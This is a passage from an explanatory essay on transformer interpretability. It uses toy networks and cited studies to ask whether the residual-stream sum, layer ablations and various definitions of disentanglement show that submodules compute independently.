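One reply is that a length and an angle are a very poor summary of a vector with hundreds of components. The BERT experiments support this, since the attention term was small but was the best single guide to word senses. Mickus and Vázquez accept that the terms could still be informative through more complicated relationships. But this doesn't explain the differences between seeds. The most harmless explanation, that the networks do the same thing with their axes rotated, fails because a rotation would leave every length and angle unchanged.

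Later studies of larger models have found some regularities using richer measures. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) uses effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions over which a set of vectors spreads. In Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, at the layer the study treats as a bottleneck, attention raised the effective rank by about 5% and the feed-forward block lowered it by about 7%. Attention raised it and the feed-forward block lowered it in both models on all three datasets. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) also reports a consistent difference between attention and feed-forward blocks across several architectures, using measures based on information. These results suggest that attention and feed-forward blocks generally do different kinds of work, but they don't show what a given block computes for a given prompt.

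Simple shares vary widely between models. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) measured them in models that handle both images and text. For text tokens in PaliGemma2-10B, attention accounted for more than 90% of what the submodules added to the residual stream. In Qwen2, attention contributed more in the early and middle layers, but the feed-forward blocks contributed heavily in the late ones. Attention's small share in BERT is therefore not a general property of transformers.

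*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares models retrained from scratch with different seeds and finds that their attention heads still differ noticeably, especially in the middle layers. The residual stream was more stable than the heads that feed into it across architectures and training methods. Separate training runs can thus reach similar totals from different parts, so a description of one head's contribution may hold for only one run.

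## Why does an exact sum not separate the computations behind it?

Two toy networks each take two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and output the sum of what their two parts, A and B, write. In both networks, A writes x₁ and B writes x₁ · x₂, but B gets x₁ from A's output in network P and from the input in network Q. With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, both networks output 2 + 6 = 8.

If we set A's output to zero and let B recompute, P's output falls to 0, because B now multiplies 0 by 3. Q's output falls only to 6, because B still receives x₁ from the input.

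P and Q have the same terms on every input, so we could not tell them apart even with a complete record of the terms. The terms of a sum therefore do not determine the computation that produced them. Intervening can reveal the difference, but only if we pick the right part. Removing B does not, because it leaves 2 in both networks.

In a toy network, we could look up what B is connected to. That helps less in a transformer, because every submodule adds to the same stream and later submodules read the total. If the embedding and A both supply x₁, B receives both copies in a single vector. The connections are the same whichever copy affects B's output, so a researcher has to examine B's weights or intervene.

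### Frozen and recomputed effects

We can work out the effect of removing A in two ways. A frozen calculation subtracts A's term and keeps everything else at its observed value, which gives 8 − 2 = 6 for both networks. A recomputed effect comes from running the later parts again without A. The frozen answer is correct for Q but not for P.

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, derives this error for an attention head and the feed-forward block of the same layer. Let r be the stream after attention, η the head's output, and g the function that normalises the stream and applies the feed-forward block. Removing the head changes the feed-forward output by

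Δ = g(r − η) − g(r)

A frozen calculation sets Δ to zero, but in P with x₂ = 3, B multiplies A's output by 3, so Δ = g(0) − g(2) = −6. Removing only the feed-forward block causes no such error within the layer, because the head runs before that block.

Khemais shows that Δ is approximately −η multiplied by the slope of g, with an error that shrinks with the square of η's length. A head that writes very little therefore disturbs the feed-forward block less, but the disturbance generally stays about as large relative to the head's own term.

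Researchers still often freeze parts of a network's calculation, because this makes most of the network linear. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) do this in *Circuit Tracing* to graph how learned features influence each other on one prompt. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the approach to diffusion models. It freezes the normalisation scales and attention weights, replaces each feed-forward block with a more interpretable substitute, and adds a stored correction for the substitute's errors so that the output for the input being studied stays the same. But Ameisen and colleagues warn that an exact match "does not guarantee" that the original model and its replacement use the same mechanisms, so they also change individual features and check whether the original model responds as the graph predicts.

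For the product x₁x₂ at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, freezing x₂ gives 3x₁. This has the right value, 6, but wrongly implies that changing x₂ would have no effect. The ordinary derivatives, 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, correctly predict the effect of small changes to either number, but multiplying them by the inputs and adding the results gives 12 instead of 6. The same trade-off applies to Golden's frozen versions of whole language models, which match the output only at the input they were computed for.

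### How the terms of a transformer depend on one another

Later submodules read what earlier ones have written, as in P, and this would happen even if every submodule were linear. Suppose A writes x₁ and B doubles A's output. Removing A then also removes B's term, but the dependence is easy to describe because we can list the path through both parts as a separate term, as in the expansion of the two-head model above. Shared normalisation scales, attention weights that depend on the stream, and non-linear feed-forward blocks are harder to deal with.

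#### Shared scales

In the earlier example, the input (3, 1, −1, −3) and the attention output (1, −1, 1, −1) added up to (4, 0, 0, −4), which has a standard deviation of 2.83. Removing the attention output lowers the standard deviation to 2.24, so the input's term in the normalised vector grows by about 26%, from (1.06, 0.35, −0.35, −1.06) to (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34), although the input hasn't changed.

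Freezing the scale can even give an effect the wrong sign. Suppose the model reads its logits directly from this vector, and the column for a candidate word is again (2, 0, −1, −1). The word's logit is 4.24, of which 3.54 comes from the input and 0.71 from attention. If we keep the scale frozen, removing attention appears to lower the logit to 3.54, but if we recompute the scale, the logit rises to 4.47.

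Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a formula for this case, in which nothing but the final normalisation comes after the removed head:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in the head's own contribution)

S and S′ are the scales before and after the removal. In the example, S/S′ is 1.26, so the first part is 1.12 and the second is −0.89, for a total of 0.23. The first part can be large because it applies to the whole logit, including what other submodules contributed.

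Rushing and Nanda tested this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, a small open model whose attention and feed-forward blocks run in parallel, so that only the final normalisation follows the head. On the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the right answer, the scale fell in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, in 99% when they used its average output, and in all cases when they used zero. Their explanation is that a head which strongly supports the right word usually points the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. For another last-layer head, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the right word's logit even though the head had been contributing positively, as in our example. They estimate that the shared scale accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair, a model's tendency to make up for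 a removed component.

Recomputing the scale after a deletion doesn't always reduce the damage. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) set four selected coordinates to zero at the inputs of the full-attention layers of two models, once with ordinary normalisation and once with the denominator frozen at its value before the deletion. Freezing the denominator raised the smaller model's average benchmark score from 4.49% to 15.23%, but lowered the larger model's from 28.91% to 22.27%. The effect of removing these coordinates therefore depends on whether the scale is recomputed, and the direction of that difference was not the same in both models.

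#### Attention weights

The attention head in the Colosseum example gave "Colosseum" a weight of 0.7 and the other three words 0.1 each. Suppose all four scores started equal, and an earlier feed-forward block raised the score for "Colosseum" by 1.95 by marking it as a landmark. Without that block, every word would get a weight of 0.25, and the head would copy much less from "Colosseum", even if its value matrix ignores the mark completely. The additive decomposition attributes the copied vector entirely to the head, and none of it to the block that changed the head's attention.

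Ameisen and colleagues may have come across a real case. They gave a model the name of a made-up organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group", followed by an opening bracket and the letter N, and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". In their graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer. They suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends. Their method takes attention as given, so the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved.

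#### Feed-forward blocks

A feed-forward block can't process the terms of its input separately, as the example with max(0, 3 − 2) showed. But it could still behave almost linearly on the inputs it actually receives. If it did, we could divide its output among the earlier terms, and the division would remain valid after one of them was removed. In BERT, as we saw, linear maps missed 30 to 60% of the variance. Later measurements on other models vary much more.

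*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) fitted a linear map to each of the 12 blocks in three small models, GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m. In GPT-2, the map explained 99.6% of the variance in the third block but only 22% in the ninth. The architecture doesn't explain the differences. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, number of layers and non-linear function, but a linear map explained 95% of the variance in GPT-2's second block and only 45% in Pythia's. When Whipp replaced these two blocks with their linear maps, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose by 1.1 in GPT-2 and by 63 in Pythia.

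The fitting method also matters. Whipp solved for the best linear map exactly. A map trained in small steps on the same GPT-2 block explained only about 25% of the variance after 3,000 steps, because a few coordinates have very large variance, which slows training. Stopping there would have made a nearly linear block look highly non-linear.

In P and Q, part B multiplies two numbers, about the simplest non-linear operation it could perform. Whipp tested whether a small number of such products could explain what the linear maps had missed. They generally couldn't. The median gain was less than one percentage point of variance explained, and the largest was 13 points. Real feed-forward blocks seem to combine their inputs in more complicated ways than the toy networks do.

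Unexplained variance need not matter for predictions, though. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced single feed-forward blocks with linear maps in six models and measured the effect on perplexity. In GPT-2 Large, no replacement raised perplexity by more than 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the smallest increase was 1.9%, but replacing the first block raised perplexity by 513%. So most of the non-linearity can be removed from many layers with little harm, but it is essential in a few.

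These results support treating some blocks as linear, but they are averages for one block at a time. Balogh found that the replacement does almost no harm at most positions but a lot at a small number of them. These positions are also hard to identify in advance. Words that seemed to need the non-linear version in one set of Wikipedia articles mostly didn't in another, and the correlation between the two sets was only 0.04. A linear description may therefore be fine for summarising typical behaviour, but it could easily be wrong about the particular prompt a researcher wants to explain.

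### GPT-2 without layer normalisation

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, removed one of these dependences from GPT-2 Small by replacing the standard deviation in each normalisation with a constant averaged over several texts. This is more drastic than freezing the standard deviation at its observed value for one input, which leaves the output unchanged. Replacing all the standard deviations at once broke the model, and further training did not repair it. Replacing them gradually, with some training in between, gave a model that predicted text almost as well as before.

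*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended the procedure to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. On held-out web text, the loss (the average prediction error per token) was 0.01 to 0.07 higher than in control models that had the same amount of extra training but kept their normalisation. These differences are small compared with the smallest control model's loss of 3.01. But on another collection of texts, the largest model's average loss was 130 instead of about 2.4, apparently because it was extremely overconfident on a tiny share of the samples.

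Baroni and colleagues then tested direct logit attribution on every attention head of GPT-2 Small by comparing the head's attributed contribution with its true direct effect. They obtained the direct effect by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing only the last normalisation. In our example, attention's attributed contribution is 0.71, but its direct effect is −0.23. The average error was 49% of the average size of the direct effects in the original GPT-2 Small, 58% in the control model, and zero in the model without normalisation.

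Attribution patching approximates activation patching with less computation. It multiplies the change in a component's output by the slope of the model's answer with respect to that output, so the model doesn't have to be run again for every patch. One test patched the residual stream before each layer, using 480 prompts in which the model has to choose the correct one of two names. The method's error was about the same with and without layer normalisation, which researchers had suspected of causing much of the error.

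These results are consistent because the two methods measure effects along different paths. Direct logit attribution follows a contribution from the final stream straight to the logits. The only non-linear step on that path is the last normalisation, so the error must be zero once its scale is constant. A patch at an earlier layer also acts through all the later submodules, where the feed-forward blocks are still non-linear and the attention weights still depend on the stream. The shared scale therefore causes all of the error for direct effects but seems to cause little of it for total effects. The experiment doesn't show whether attention or the feed-forward blocks cause more of the remaining error, and the finding on total effects comes from one task in the smallest model.

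Even perfect scores on both tests would not show that the submodules work independently. If B doubled A's output, the slope would predict the effect of any patch exactly, even though B would depend completely on A. P and Q have no normalisation, so direct logit attribution is exact for both and gives A a direct effect of 2 in each. That value is correct, but it doesn't show that removing A eliminates P's entire output.

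The model also uses the shared scale. GPT-2 Medium has a few "confidence neurons" in its last feed-forward block that change all logits by about the same amount, so direct logit attribution gives them almost no role in choosing between words. Yet when Baroni and colleagues replaced these neurons' activations with their averages, the original model's predictions got worse, while those of the model without normalisation did not change. These neurons therefore work through the scale, making the model less certain when they lengthen the stream and more certain when they shorten it. This may partly explain why the models without normalisation were overconfident.

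Removing normalisation also changes other things inside the model. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first position of a text grows to a length of about 3,600, much longer than at other positions. Without normalisation, its length stays between about 300 and 500. The altered model is easier to analyse, but Heimersheim says that we don't know whether findings about it carry over to the original.

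### What if the sum only describes contributions?

None of this counts against the equation itself, because Mickus and colleagues said they meant the sum only to describe what each submodule adds. They also had some reason to think that such a description would be useful. Earlier research had found that transformers tolerate some reordering of their layers and some extra computation between them. If so, what a layer adds probably doesn't depend much on exactly what its neighbours do, and it is reasonable to characterise the layer by its output.

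That argument supports approximate independence at best. A model can keep most of its performance after two layers swap places even if each layer adjusts to the other in normal use. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers often adjust to each other in this way. The size of these adjustments has to be measured.

Contributions are also hard to keep apart from effects in practice. In their conclusion, Mickus and colleagues ask whether we can explain transformers by looking only at attention, if attention accounts for just 30% of the embeddings. A term's share of the sum can't settle this, because it doesn't determine how much the output changes when the component is removed. In both P and Q, A's term is 2 out of 8, or 25%, but removing A takes away 25% of Q's output and all of P's.

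## What would count as disentangled computation?

Disentangled computation has no agreed definition. The papers that come closest to defining it were mostly written for other purposes, such as finding flaws in activation patching or making classifiers easier to verify, but they contain four criteria that could serve as definitions. We might require that the effects of two parts add together, that damaging one part leaves what the other does intact, that the parts match the steps of an algorithm, or that smaller models with little in common can replace the whole model. We can try these criteria on networks P and Q, which both output x₁ + x₁x₂ but differ in whether part B gets x₁ from part A or directly from the input.

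### Disentangled representations

Most research on disentanglement is about representations. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) gave the first formal definition. It starts from changes in the world that alter one property and leave the others unchanged. The paper's example is a grid with a single object that can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour. A representation of this world is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces, one for each type of change, and each type of change affects only its own subspace. The subspaces can have several dimensions and don't have to align with single coordinates. A stricter version also requires each change to act linearly on its subspace.

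This definition depends on a chosen list of changes, and some lists don't work. For example, rotations around the three axes can't have separate subspaces, because turning an object by 90° around one axis and then around another gives a different result from making the same turns in the opposite order. Higgins and colleagues leave finding a useful list to later work.

*Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) expresses a similar idea in terms of functions. It considers the function that maps the true factors to the data and then to the representation, and calls the representation modular if each of its parts depends on only one factor. For a colour c and a position p, (2c, p³) is modular, but (c + p, c − p) is not. *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (2023) compares several definitions and argues that the two defining properties are modularity and explicitness.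 Explicitness means roughly that we can recover the factors from the representation.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning a disentangled representation from unlabelled data alone is impossible without assumptions about both the models and the data. In the simplest case, two independent factors u and v each have a standard normal distribution. The mixtures (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2 are also independent and have the same distribution. Either pair could therefore have generated exactly the same data, and a representation that separates one pair entangles the other. The theorem extends this to any set of independent factors with a probability density.

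The proof doesn't rule out success in practice, because real data may have structure that methods with the right assumptions can exploit. But when Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets, random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the method. They found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels.

This theorem doesn't directly apply to a trained transformer, because a researcher studying one has its weights and can intervene in it. Disentangled representations wouldn't settle whether the computation is disentangled. The vector that B reads in network P could store x₁ and x₂ in separate coordinates, and B would still multiply them. *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (2018) uses a definition that is a little closer to the network's workings. It divides an internal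 representation into modules and calls the division disentangled if any change to one module still leads to a valid change in the output.

In the master's thesis *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models*, Whitney (2016) called for disentanglement in the computation itself. Whitney objected that an ordinary feed-forward network carries out its entire computation for every input and is clearly divided only into layers. Whitney contrasted this with a short Python program for FizzBuzz, an exercise in which multiples of three become "fizz" and multiples of five become "buzz". One function tests for divisibility by three, another tests for divisibility by five, and a third joins the results. Each function has a small, clearly defined input and output, and a programmer could reuse it elsewhere.

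Whitney then built a network in which a controller decides how much each of several small layers contributes to the output. Training gradually pushed the controller towards using a single layer for each input. On a set of simple vector operations, such as rotating the entries or swapping the two halves, each operation ended up in its own layer. The controller received a label for the operation, so it didn't have to work out which one was needed. Whitney measures disentanglement by how strongly the controller concentrates on one layer. By that measure P and Q look the same, because both use A and B on every input.

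### Parts whose effects add

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a way to measure whether a part's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. It takes four runs. Let a be the normal input and a′ a baseline input. M(a) is the part's output on a, and Y(a, M(a′)) is the model's answer when it processes a but the part's output comes from a′. The interaction is

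INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

The interaction is the part's effect when the rest of the model processes the normal input, minus its effect when the rest processes the baseline. If the part has the same effect in both cases, the interaction is zero.

For P and Q, let the normal input be x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the baseline be zeros, and the part be A.

| Run | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Normal input | 8 | 8 |
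| Baseline input, A's output from the normal input | 2 | 2 |
| Normal input, A's output from the baseline | 0 | 6 |
| Baseline input | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 6 | 0 |

In P, A's output is worth 8 when x₂ is 3 and 2 when x₂ is 0, while in Q it is worth 2 in both cases.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also state a condition, additive separability, that guarantees zero interaction. Suppose we move the part's contribution a fraction s of the way from its baseline value to its normal value, and everything that bypasses the part a fraction t of the way. The condition holds if the output is always a function of s plus a function of t. Q's output is 2s + 6t², which meets the condition. P's output is 2s + 6st, which does not, because 6st can't be written as a function of s plus a function of t.

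The square in Q's formula shows that the condition allows a part to be non-linear inside, since B multiplies two numbers. If we treat x₁ and x₂ as the two parts, their interaction is 8 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 6 in both networks. This number depends only on the function from input to output, so rearranging the parts can't remove it. In Q the whole interaction is inside B, whereas in P it is between A and the rest.

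An interaction of zero can also be uninformative. For any baseline, A's interaction in P equals the change in x₁ times the change in x₂, so it is zero if only x₁ changes. With a baseline of x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 3, for example, it is 8 − 8 − 0 + 0 = 0. In a third network, where B squares A's output, the interaction is zero for every pair of inputs because nothing bypasses A, even though removing A would remove everything. So the absence of interaction doesn't mean that the parts are independent, and even showing that there is no interaction requires testing inputs that differ in many ways.

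### Damage that spares the other function

Neuroscientists use a different test, called double dissociation. If damage to one brain region impairs recognition of faces but not words, and damage to another does the reverse, they conclude that the two abilities rely on separable machinery. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) defines functional modularity in artificial networks by this test.

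They ablate each of two parts in turn and measure four losses of accuracy: the loss that each ablation causes on its own task, and the collateral loss that it causes on the other. Their index is

DDI = max(0, smaller intended loss − larger collateral loss)

Suppose the two ablations reduce accuracy on their own tasks by 60 and 50 percentage points, and on the other task by 10 and 5. The index is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, compared with 1 for a perfect dissociation.

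For the toy networks, the two functions are supplying x₁ and supplying x₁x₂. In Q, removing A destroys only the first function and removing B destroys only the second, so the index is 1. In P, removing A destroys both functions, so the index is 0.

Whether a network's computations look separate can depend on what counts as a part. Saha and colleagues tested recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence step by step) that had learned 11 simple cognitive tasks, and compared two tasks that have no computation in common. In networks with the tanh activation function, removing groups of neurons gave an index of 0.00. The index rose to 0.37 when they rotated the network's vector before removing subspaces, and to 0.47 when they used a more general linear map instead of a rotation. In networks with another activation function, softplus, removing groups of neurons gave 0.59. A network can therefore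 look entangled when we remove groups of neurons, yet have functions that we can damage separately by removing subspaces.

The evidence for transformers is weaker. Saha and colleagues learned one subspace for syntax and one for meaning in Pythia and GPT-2 models, then checked whether a sentence's nearest neighbours in each subspace shared its grammatical template or its meaning. The subspaces did differ in this way, but this test, like a probe, only measures what the vectors encode. Saha and colleagues leave testing these models' abilities with ablations to future work.

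Double dissociation allows two functions to share machinery, as long as neither of the ablated parts contains it. But it penalizes any process with several steps. P gets the lowest possible score because it computes one value and passes it to a second step, as much ordinary software does. The test also requires two functions that we can name in advance and measure separately, which is easy for laboratory tasks but harder for most of what a language model does.

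### Parts that match the steps of an algorithm

Under the third definition, called causal abstraction, a dependence like the one in P is not a defect as long as we can account for it. We write down an algorithm, specify which part of the network represents each of the algorithm's variables, and check that intervening on a variable and on the corresponding part of the network gives matching results. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) sets out the formal versions, building on other researchers' earlier definitions.

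An algorithm here is a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones. A function τ translates every state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and every algorithm state must have at least one network state behind it. A second function, ω, translates interventions. The match holds if, for every intervention I that we allow,

τ(network's state after I) = algorithm's state after ω(I)

For network P, a suitable algorithm is v₁ = x₁, v₂ = v₁x₂, y = v₁ + v₂, where A represents v₁ and B represents v₂. For Q, the second step becomes v₂ = x₁x₂. With our usual inputs, setting v₁ to zero gives y = 0 in the first algorithm and y = 6 in the second. Removing A has the same effect in the corresponding networks, so each network matches only its own algorithm.

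Sutter and colleagues point out that this isn't enough, because τ itself may be "highly entangled". For instance, the value of a single variable could depend on every neuron in the network. A constructive abstraction therefore requires the value of each variable to depend only on its own set of neurons, and these sets can't overlap. Some neurons may belong to no set.

That is often too strict, since networks tend to spread information over many neurons. Suppose one neuron holds x₁ + x₂ and another holds x₁ − x₂. With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, they contain 5 and −1, and neither neuron represents x₁ on its own. A distributed abstraction first applies an invertible function, the alignment map, to each layer's vector and then divides up the result. Here the map takes half the sum and half the difference of the two neurons, which gives back 2 and 3. To set x₁ to 7, we change the 2 to 7 and apply the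 inverse map, which sets the neurons to 10 and 4.

Researchers usually test a match by swapping values between inputs, much as in activation patching. In one task that Sutter and colleagues use, a network receives four items and must determine whether two comparisons agree: whether the first item equals the second, and whether the third equals the fourth. Given A, A, B, C, the comparisons disagree, so the answer is no. An algorithm might store the result of the first comparison in a variable. If we replace that variable with its value from an input whose first two items differ, both comparisons give "different" and the answer becomes yes. If the network matches the algorithm, swapping the corresponding part of its vector should change its answer too. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction*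 (2023) describes activation patching and path patching as special cases of this approach, and also covers approximate matches between a network and an algorithm.

This definition is the most informative of the four, because the matched algorithm describes what each part does and what it depends on. But a match is only as informative as the algorithm. The one-line algorithm y = x₁ + x₁x₂ has no intermediate variables, so it matches P and Q equally well and doesn't separate anything. The alignment map also needs limits. Sutter and colleagues prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that without such limits any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for it.

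### Smaller models in place of a large one

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, propose a definition for classifiers that borrows from software engineering. They try to replace a model with several smaller components, one for each class, which vote on the answer. Let S be the set of units (such as neurons) in the original model, and Sₖ the set that component k uses. The division is valid if it meets three conditions:

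- on borderline inputs, where a small change could alter the original model's answer, the components together give a different answer at most a fraction ε of the time
- for any two components, |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / |Sᵢ ∪ Sⱼ| ≤ γ, so they don't have too many units in common
- |Sₖ| / |S| ≤ 1 − η, so each component is clearly smaller than the original

Lee and colleagues focus on borderline inputs because two models can have similar overall accuracy and still disagree about difficult cases. They use the 20% of inputs with the smallest gap between the two highest logits. They set ε to 0.1, γ to 0.5 and η to 0.3.

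Both conditions are necessary. Copies of the original model, one per class, would match its outputs perfectly without separating anything. Components with no units in common could easily give wrong answers. The experiments came close to both failures. The table shows results for a small BERT model that sorts texts into 14 categories (DBPedia-14) or four (AG News). The first two rows show Lee and colleagues' own method, which learns what to keep for each class and leaves the weights unchanged. The other rows show existing pruning methods.

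| Task and method | Changed answers (limit 0.1) | Largest overlap (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14, learned masks | 0.052 | 0.363 |
| AG News, learned masks | 0.213 | 0.395 |
| DBPedia-14, Wanda pruning of single weights | 0.010 | 0.994 |
| DBPedia-14, pruning by mutual information | 0.349 | 0.867 |

Only the first row satisfies the contract. Two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, failed in every configuration because their components either changed too many answers or used nearly the same parts of the network.

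Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers can be divided in this way and vision models can't. One small BERT model that passed on one task and failed on another is weak evidence for so broad a conclusion. The pass is also less impressive than it sounds. Each component keeps half of the units, and two halves chosen at random would have an overlap score of about 0.33. At the observed maximum of 0.363, each component shares just over half of its units with the other. The contract applies to the combined vote, so it can hold even when a single component is poor. On DBPedia-14, the worst component disagreed with the original model on about half of the borderline inputs, and the other components compensated.

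P and Q aren't classifiers, but we can adapt the contract by asking for one component that supplies x₁ and another that supplies x₁x₂. In Q these are A and B, which don't overlap. In P the second component needs both A and B. The overlap is exactly 0.5, just within the limit, but P fails the contract because the second component is as large as the whole network.

### Is any interaction too much?

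Three of the four definitions favour Q. If disentanglement ruled out all interaction between a network's parts, a disentangled network could do very little. If not even the inputs interacted, the output would be a sum of separate functions of each input. Such a network can't detect whether two tokens are the same. Suppose each token is either 0 or 1, and write the network's score for tokens u and v as f(u) + g(v). The scores of the two equal pairs, (0, 0) and (1, 1), add up to f(0) + f(1) + g(0) + g(1), and so do the scores of the two unequal pairs. So no threshold can have both equal pairs above it and both unequal pairs below it. Attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token rely on this kind of comparison.

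We could instead allow interactions inside parts but not between them, as in Q. A part could then no longer combine another part's result with anything else. This doesn't matter in Q, because A only copies x₁ and B can get the same number from the input. But if A needed ten layers to compute its result, B would have to repeat that computation, and deep networks are useful largely because later layers can build on earlier ones.

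A more reasonable standard is that interactions be few and explicit. Most pairs of parts would not interact, and for the rest we could say what depends on what, and how. Whitney's FizzBuzz program meets this standard because its functions depend on each other only through the values they pass.

"Few" matters because there are so many possible interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the joint effect of patching several parts equals the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction term for every group of two or more. BERT's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and more than 10^43 larger groups. No one could write down the interaction terms unless nearly all of them were negligible and could be left out.

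Some transformers come close to the standard because people designed them that way. Tracr compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. It gives each variable its own subspace of the residual stream, at right angles to the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions in 129 such transformers. In 99 of them, every interaction was smaller than 0.00001. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a part changed the output. An interaction can be nonzero only when an operation uses the patched variable together with something else that has changed, for example when it compares two counts. Anyone who has the program can look up where that happens, but ordinary training doesn't provide one.

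"Explicit" is harder to define. Causal abstraction probably offers the best definition, since the algorithm lists every dependence. For P, only one entry matters, v₂ = v₁x₂. But an algorithm with thousands of entangled steps would also list every dependence, so the definition would have to limit the algorithm's length as well as the complexity of the alignment map. Nobody has established what those limits should be.

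Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue for using interactions as a diagnostic instead of trying to eliminate them from the analysis. Researchers can use the size and sign of interactions to detect that a part's effect depends on the prompt, or that two mechanisms with no components in common still affect each other. In their view, a modular description of a part's role has to explain that part's interactions.

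### Is there one right way to divide a network?

Philosophers who study mechanisms in biology and neuroscience have dealt with a similar problem, and some have applied their ideas to neural networks. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, the causal interactions between them, and the organisation through which they produce the behaviour. On this view, an explanation has to include the interactions, and P is as good a mechanism as Q.

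*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) distinguishes structural decomposition, which divides a system by the physical features of its parts, from functional decomposition, which divides it by their roles. A further step, localisation, assigns the roles to the parts and requires evidence that something in the system performs each role. The sum for BERT is a structural decomposition, because the architecture determines its terms. It doesn't identify the roles, which may not match the structure. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) notes that mechanisms generally don't map neatly onto single neurons, attention heads or layers, and looks for them in the network's parameters instead.

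Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the best way to divide a network into parts depends on the purpose, such as controlling its outputs, understanding how it generalises or detecting deception. They doubt that each network has one true set of parts, although many interpretability researchers write as if it did. Similarly, a biologist may study an organ, a cell or a molecule, and none of these levels is the only correct one. The firing of a neuron is a simple event in an account of a brain circuit, but it has its own mechanism, which involves the opening and closing of ion channels. In Q, we can treat B as a single part if we only want to know what happens without it, but to explain why its output changes with x₂, we have to look inside it, where we find an interaction.

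On this view, whether a computation is disentangled depends partly on what we want to do, but some divisions are still better than others. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. For example, we can remove A's contribution and keep the product x₁x₂ in Q but not in P, whatever level of description we prefer.

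## How strongly do a transformer's submodules depend on one another?

A trained transformer would come close to having few, explicit interactions if most of its submodules behaved much the same regardless of what the others did. One reason to expect this is that transformers still work surprisingly well when their layers are heavily altered.

### Swapping and skipping layers

The studies that Mickus and colleagues cited found that transformers tolerate some reordering of their layers. In larger language models, too, deleting a middle layer or swapping it with its neighbour usually reduces accuracy only slightly, although the first and last few layers are much harder to do without. Engineers also insert small new blocks, called adapters, between the layers of a trained model, but they train the adapters to fit, so this is weaker evidence of how much disturbance the original layers tolerate.

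The residual stream makes this robustness possible because deleting a layer removes one addition to the stream, and the outputs of earlier layers still reach the later ones.

Swapping two layers can leave the output unchanged even when one layer depends on the other. Suppose each layer subtracts a fifth of whatever number the stream holds. Starting from 10, the first subtracts 2 and the second subtracts 1.6, which leaves 6.4. Swapping them changes nothing because they are identical. But the second layer's contribution still depends on the first, because it would subtract 2 instead of 1.6 if the first layer were removed.

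More generally, let layers f and g each add a small vector to the stream x. To a first approximation, swapping them changes the result by

(response of g to f's output) − (response of f to g's output)

In the example, both responses are 0.4, so they cancel. A swap only tests whether the two dependences differ.

The results of skipping a layer can also be misleading. Performance may drop little because the layer did little, or because later layers changed their outputs to compensate, in which case the small drop is a sign of dependence. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to remove parts separately and together, or check how the remaining parts respond. They have done much of this work on a single task.

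### The indirect object task

The task is called indirect object identification. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". The usual score is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 attention heads that performs this task in GPT-2 Small. Some early heads detect that "John" occurs twice. These include duplicate-token heads, and previous-token heads that work with induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token. Four "S-inhibition" heads (S stands for subject) pass this information to the last word and steer later heads away from "John". Three "name movers" then attend to "Mary" and copy it towards the output. Two "negative name movers" push towards the wrong name. The remaining eight heads are "backup name movers", which the researchers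 chose because they had a noticeable direct effect on the answer once the three name movers were removed.

### What patching measures

Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied their interaction formula to this circuit, using 1,000 pairs of prompts. The second prompt in each pair has the same wording but different names, none of them repeated.

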